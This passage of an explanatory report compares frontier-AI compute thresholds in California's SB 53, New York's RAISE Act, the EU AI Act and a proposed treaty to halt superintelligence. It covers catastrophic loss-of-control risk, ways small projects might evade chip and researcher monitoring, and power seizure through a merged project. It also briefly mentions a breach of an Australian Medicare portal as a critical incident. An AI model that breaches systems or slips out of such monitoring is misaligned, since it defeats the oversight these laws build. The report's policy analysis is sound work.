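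| Proposed agreement | Over 10²² | More than 16 advanced chips in one cluster | Approval and monitoring, with a ban above 10²⁴ | No government has adopted it |

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

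- Every frontier developer has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect safety staff who report dangers.
- A large frontier developer also has to publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

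Only large frontier developers face the law's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which hurt nobody, probably would not have counted.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

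California's legislators wrote in the law that they wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill much narrower than its predecessor and its approach very light-touch. The law affected few companies at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

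Another finding in SB 53 warns that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and could require new legislation. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. New York's legislators copied many of California's findings but left out the two about smaller companies.

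Congress could still override the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. By December nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### The European Union

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no such risk despite its size.

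The Act has no revenue test for these duties, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules, lists this power and the lower threshold among the differences in scope. Designation could cover a small developer with an unusually efficient method, but only if officials learn about the model in time. It also makes it harder for a company to predict which rules will apply.

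### Developers that fall between the thresholds

The American revenue test exempts the neolabs from most duties, however much computing they buy. At the price and efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, which SSI could easily pay from the roughly $7 billion it has raised. But SSI has no product to sell, so its revenue is presumably far below $500 million. It would therefore not have to publish a safety framework and could not be fined under SB 53.

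New York nearly avoided this gap. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in 2025 covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Revenue measures how easily a company can afford to comply, but spending on computing is a better guide to whether it could build something dangerous.

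The next table applies the rules to four developers, assuming each is within the relevant jurisdiction.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with high revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | All duties | Systemic-risk duties | Banned |
| Neolab with no revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties, no fines | Systemic-risk duties | Banned |
| Developer of a model like V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | None | Lighter duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Banned |
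| Hobbyist with one chip, 3 × 10²¹ operations | None | None | No approval needed |

A model like V3 is too small to be covered by the American laws but is more than three times the size the agreement allows. The American laws also do not cover most people who modify open-weight models. SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer itself has used or intends to use, so a team that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards does not become a frontier developer.

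The earlier example of four large developers, three careless followers and 100 hobbyists can illustrate how much it could matter where the size limit is set. Suppose a law halves *b*, the chance of losing control catastrophically, for everyone it covers. This assumption is generous, since SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

| Developers covered (invented figures) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
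| The four large developers | 36.3% |
| The large developers and the three followers | 21.7% |
| Everyone, including the hobbyists | 21.7% |

Extending the law to the followers cuts risk by almost 15 percentage points, while extending it to the hobbyists cuts it by about 0.02 points. On these figures, legislators were right to exempt hobbyists but may have exempted too many of the companies just behind the leaders.

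SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would set a different threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The bill would limit the share of computing that these developers may use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Because the threshold is based on spending, a neolab could eventually be covered without any revenue. But Z.ai, which spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, could stay below the threshold and keep going while the leading developers slowed down.

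### The agreement to prevent superintelligence

Aaron Scher, who compared building an AGI to drawing balls from an urn, also co-wrote the strictest of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades.

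The proposed treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train below 10²² without permission. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the ban on further training would start at 10²³. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

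Inspectors can't enforce a compute limit unless they know where the chips are. Governments would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility, or declare the facility it was already in. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. The coalition would also track new chips, starting at the factory.

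Compute limits would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding more efficient methods, so the treaty would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and protect whistleblowers. If a country or company persisted with a banned project, the coalition could apply sanctions and eventually use other means to disrupt the project.

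Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They treat compute as a usable substitute and set the limits low to leave a margin for error. In 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

### How quickly 16 chips reach the lowest limit

The time a training run takes is

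time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that training runs at half that speed, so 16 chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² in about 7.3 days.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
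| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 2,048 | 1.4 hours | 5.7 days |

Scher and colleagues call their efficiency assumption optimistic. DeepSeek's chips, which have similar computing power, averaged about a third of the assumed speed while training V3. At that rate, 16 chips would need three weeks to reach the monitored level and almost six years to reach the banned level.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists could afford. But renting enough chips for 10²² operations costs only about $16,000, at $2 per chip-hour and DeepSeek's efficiency. A university group or a small startup could easily pay that, and would then need inspectors from two governments to be present.

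### Yudkowsky's case for stopping everyone

The reasoning behind such a low limit resembles an argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a September 2021 online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he blamed the technical difficulty. Even if a handful of projects coordinated, he said, they could do nothing "to prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone" three months to two years later.

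He imagined DeepMind building AGI first and behaving responsibly. Another developer would follow within about a year. If that was Anthropic, it might show restraint too. But within another two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's researchers, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that stole copies from one another. A fourth group would run the system at full power even if three others declined to.

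The participant suggested that responsible projects could build an aligned AGI and use it to stop the rest. Yudkowsky answered that an AI powerful enough to do this would be too hard to align in the time available. The participant also pointed out that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would build one anyway, because they would expect it to be exciting or profitable and not to destroy the world.

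This argument supports both sides of the dispute about small projects, but at different times. Yudkowsky did not expect a hobbyist to build the first AGI. He thought hobbyists would become dangerous only after larger developers had done the work and their methods or code had spread. By then, persuading a few leaders to cooperate would come too late.

The spread of AI since 2021 fits his timing fairly well, because the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best public closed one. But the claim that no AI could safely hold off the next group is still a prediction. If the leaders solved alignment within those three months, or if ordinary defences worked, a late and careless project might not be fatal.

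Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that a partial pause would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought the world would never agree to shut down progress in computing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is less drastic, since existing AI services and chip production could continue, but it would still need far more cooperation than Yudkowsky expected. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

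### Fixed limits and falling costs

More efficient training weakens every fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. A project could then, without asking for approval, reach the capability that the treaty bans. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that small developers gain much less from better algorithms, the same reduction would take them about eleven years.

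The research restrictions are meant to prevent this. If they slowed progress to 20% a year, the same hundredfold fall would take about 25 years. However, the restrictions would have to stop sudden advances as well as steady ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

They also acknowledge that the treaty would fail if a new method needed very little computing. By the earlier estimate, the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects would take about 2 × 10²² operations to train. That is only twice the lowest limit, so a method that needed less than half as many operations would fall below it. Sixteen chips running at the assumed speed could train the AI Byrnes expects in about two weeks.

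A project can also build on existing open-weight models. DeepSeek used distillation to teach smaller models to reason, which would take less than 10²² operations at V3's efficiency. The treaty would allow this without approval unless officials classified the method as restricted research.

The American laws have a similar weakness. As algorithms improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will eventually match today's models trained with 10²⁶, and SB 53 will not cover it. The laws also have the opposite weakness, because as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold even if they are no nearer to the frontier. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks made this complaint about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes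 him as saying that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Raising the threshold would address Sacks's objection but exempt even more of the efficient models. That is acceptable if only the most capable models in the world are dangerous, in which case the threshold should rise with the frontier. But if every model above some fixed capability is dangerous, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

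SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and it must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions still to be made. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But most of that evidence will come from large companies, so it will reveal little about whether small ones are dangerous.

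### The price of watching harmless projects

A strict limit catches more dangerous projects but also far more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 projects a year train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and one of them is dangerous. A screening test that is right 99% of the time would probably flag the dangerous project, along with about 100 harmless ones. Inspectors would have to investigate every flagged project, and the projects that weren't flagged would still have handed over their code and data.

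Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty's limit is 16. If inspectors suspected a hidden cluster, they could demand access within 24 hours, but only 20 times a year in any one country unless the coalition's governing council changed the number.

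Monitoring people would be even harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could plausibly track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A few people working on a new method with ordinary hardware might escape notice. The treaty would therefore work better against companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, which need large clusters, than against the obscure group that Byrnes worries about.

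Governments could also abuse a system that tracks researchers and centralises chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. These safeguards might protect people in countries with independent courts, but they would be much weaker in an authoritarian state that already wanted to monitor its scientists.

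The treaty proposal also assumed that governments would act soon. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Companies such as Discovery Loop now use AI agents for this purpose. Controlling what existing models do would require much closer monitoring than controlling the training of new ones.

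### Merging the leading projects

Another way to reduce the number of dangerous projects is to combine them. In a 2024 note, Forethought tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another, but it might push China to race harder. Forethought worried most that a merger would concentrate power, since whoever ran the project would face no Western rival.

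The example with four large developers shows how these effects trade off. If the four work separately, their combined risk of causing a catastrophe is 9.6%. Suppose they merge and pool their resources, giving the single project an 80% chance of reaching dangerous capability and the same 5% chance of losing control if it does. The risk falls to 4%.

Suppose that success also gives the project's leaders a chance to seize power permanently, and that this would be an equal catastrophe. If the merger makes such a takeover 7 percentage points more likely, given success, the combined risk is 80% of 12%, or 9.6%, so the merger does not reduce the overall risk. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest increase in the danger from the project's leaders can cancel a large reduction in the danger from its AI.

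A merger would also not stop anyone outside it, such as Chinese developers or a neolab with a new method. It could, however, give the merged project more time for safety work if that project pulled further ahead. Scher and colleagues give a joint project a smaller role. They suggest that a careful, globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for eventually lifting their proposed ban.

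### Making society harder to harm

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), favour institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the slower adaptation of people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

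Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by repairing software faster, detecting outbreaks earlier or keeping backup systems for essential services. It is especially useful in this dispute because nobody has to decide which projects are credible. Better-protected hospitals are safer from an AI whether it was built by OpenAI, a neolab or an unknown hobbyist.

In the example with large developers, followers and hobbyists, the total risk was 39.5%. If there is a 50% chance that society's defences would stop any AI these projects lost control of, the risk falls to about 20%. That is a slightly larger reduction than halving *b* for every developer would achieve, and it requires no registration or inspection.

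Governments and companies have to pay for resilience continuously, often without seeing any benefit, and a single badly protected system can undo much of the work.

Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough against superintelligence, partly because, as Scher argued in the urn comment, attack can be easier than defence. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may gain new abilities before the defenders have finished responding to the old ones. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. If so, the same defences would fail against every project at once, and the 50% in the example would be far too high.

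The case for resilience is therefore strongest for AIs that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect society to have time to adapt to such AIs, but Scher and colleagues fear that AI could pass through that stage in months or a few years, before most of the repairs are finished.
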